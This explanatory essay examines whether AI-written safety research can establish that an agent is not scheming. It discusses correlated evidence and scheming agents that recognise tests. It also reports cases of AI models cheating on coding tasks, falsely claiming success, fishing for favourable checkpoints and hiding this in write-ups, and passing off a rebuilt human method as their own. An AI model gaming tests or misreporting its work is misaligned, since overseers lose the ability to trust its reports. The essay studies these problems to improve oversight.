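The second route doesn't require an error in any single paper. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, so if the theory is wrong, none of the ten papers' evidence holds up.

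A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Ten papers each report a different test. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming agent has a 55% chance of passing each test. Before the tests, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. The agent passes all ten.

If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has only a 0.55¹⁰, or 0.25%, chance of passing them all. The probability that this agent is scheming is then also about 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

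Suppose there is a 10% chance that a scheming agent can recognise all these tests, in which case it passes every one. Otherwise it has a 50% chance of passing each. Its chance of passing any one test is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is still 55%, so the figure in every paper is correct. But its chance of passing all ten is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10%. The probability that an agent that passes all ten is scheming is therefore about 9%, or 1 in 11. Ninety more tests with the same weakness would hardly lower that probability.

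A reviewer could check all ten papers perfectly and find nothing to correct, because the error is in how the papers are combined, as it was in the report on electric buses.

Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the connection either, because three findings can depend on one another even if no two of them do. For example, tossing two fair coins produces three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help anyone guess another, but any two of them determine the third.

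A developer could base the assessment on a few key papers, which would make the connections easier to trace. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that debate and decomposition don't yet solve the problem, because existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain findings that depend on one another.

### How much of the argument rests on evidence

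Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and some of their claims are better supported than others. The arithmetic behind the second route is sound, but nobody knows how strongly the findings of real safety research depend on one another. Pooled AI reviewers often missed the same errors, which makes strong dependence between AI agents plausible.

Bowkis and colleagues cite tests by AI companies to show that agents make misleading errors. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But the companies caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present.

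Wen and colleagues provide the best experimental support for the claim that training selects for errors people miss. But their evaluators had ten minutes and a short program, which is far from the situation of specialists who can spend weeks on a paper and repeat its experiments. In the paper that makes the claim, the file name is only an illustration, and the idea that people will be unable to follow future research is a prediction. That paper also doesn't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, a comparison its conclusion depends on.

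A further premise is that alignment research can't correct its mistakes the way other sciences usually do. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. But a developer might deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone found the mistake in its assessment. The premise is weaker if milder warning signs appear first, as they often do with current models, for example when a model's written reasoning contains a bad intention. However, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods that work on today's models will keep working on models more capable than people.

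### Experts who caught poor AI research

In two recent tests, experts did catch poor research by AI agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

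The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the ideas too soon. One agent tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no method of that type could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which earlier papers had reported similar results and what a convincing experiment would look like. An ordinary referee may have only a few hours and little knowledge of the topic. When the same conference had two committees judge one set of papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

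The original authors also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers and favoured ideas that resembled their own. This bias probably doesn't explain the two rejections, because both reviewers said the agents' first ideas were similar to theirs.

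Finding some of the flaws didn't require special knowledge. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the same objections, including the one about concluding too much from a few failed attempts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were also bad, so the test can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

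Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt in the papers to make results look better than they were. The papers were also badly written and over the page limit. Catching them is therefore weak evidence that experts would catch research that was wrong but convincing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a second test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after allowing for how much it slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, but its write-up claimed one.

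Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned these repeats only in passing, and Sol's left out its own.

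Epoch's staff could see through this because they had the transcripts of the models' work, checked each result, and knew how large a gain was possible. Someone with only the write-ups would have had little reason to be suspicious. Knowing the human method also helped when they tested newer models, which had probably seen it in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without crediting it. A reviewer who didn't know the original might have mistaken this for a discovery.

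The problem extends beyond these few models. Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. The article adds that the study highlights the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still fall short too, with none of six meeting Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

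Reviewers in safety research could have some of the same advantages, such as full transcripts and time to repeat experiments, but they can't check their conclusions against a known answer, because nobody has an independent record of whether a new agent is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions with known answers. For example, one team could hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

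AI help with checking is improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on papers that evaluate government policies. In about a year and a half, the best detection rate on papers with a single error rose from around 30% to 99%. The errors came from a list of known types, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the checkers catch mistakes that nobody has thought to list. A checker that examines one paper at a time would also find nothing wrong with any of the ten papers on scheming.
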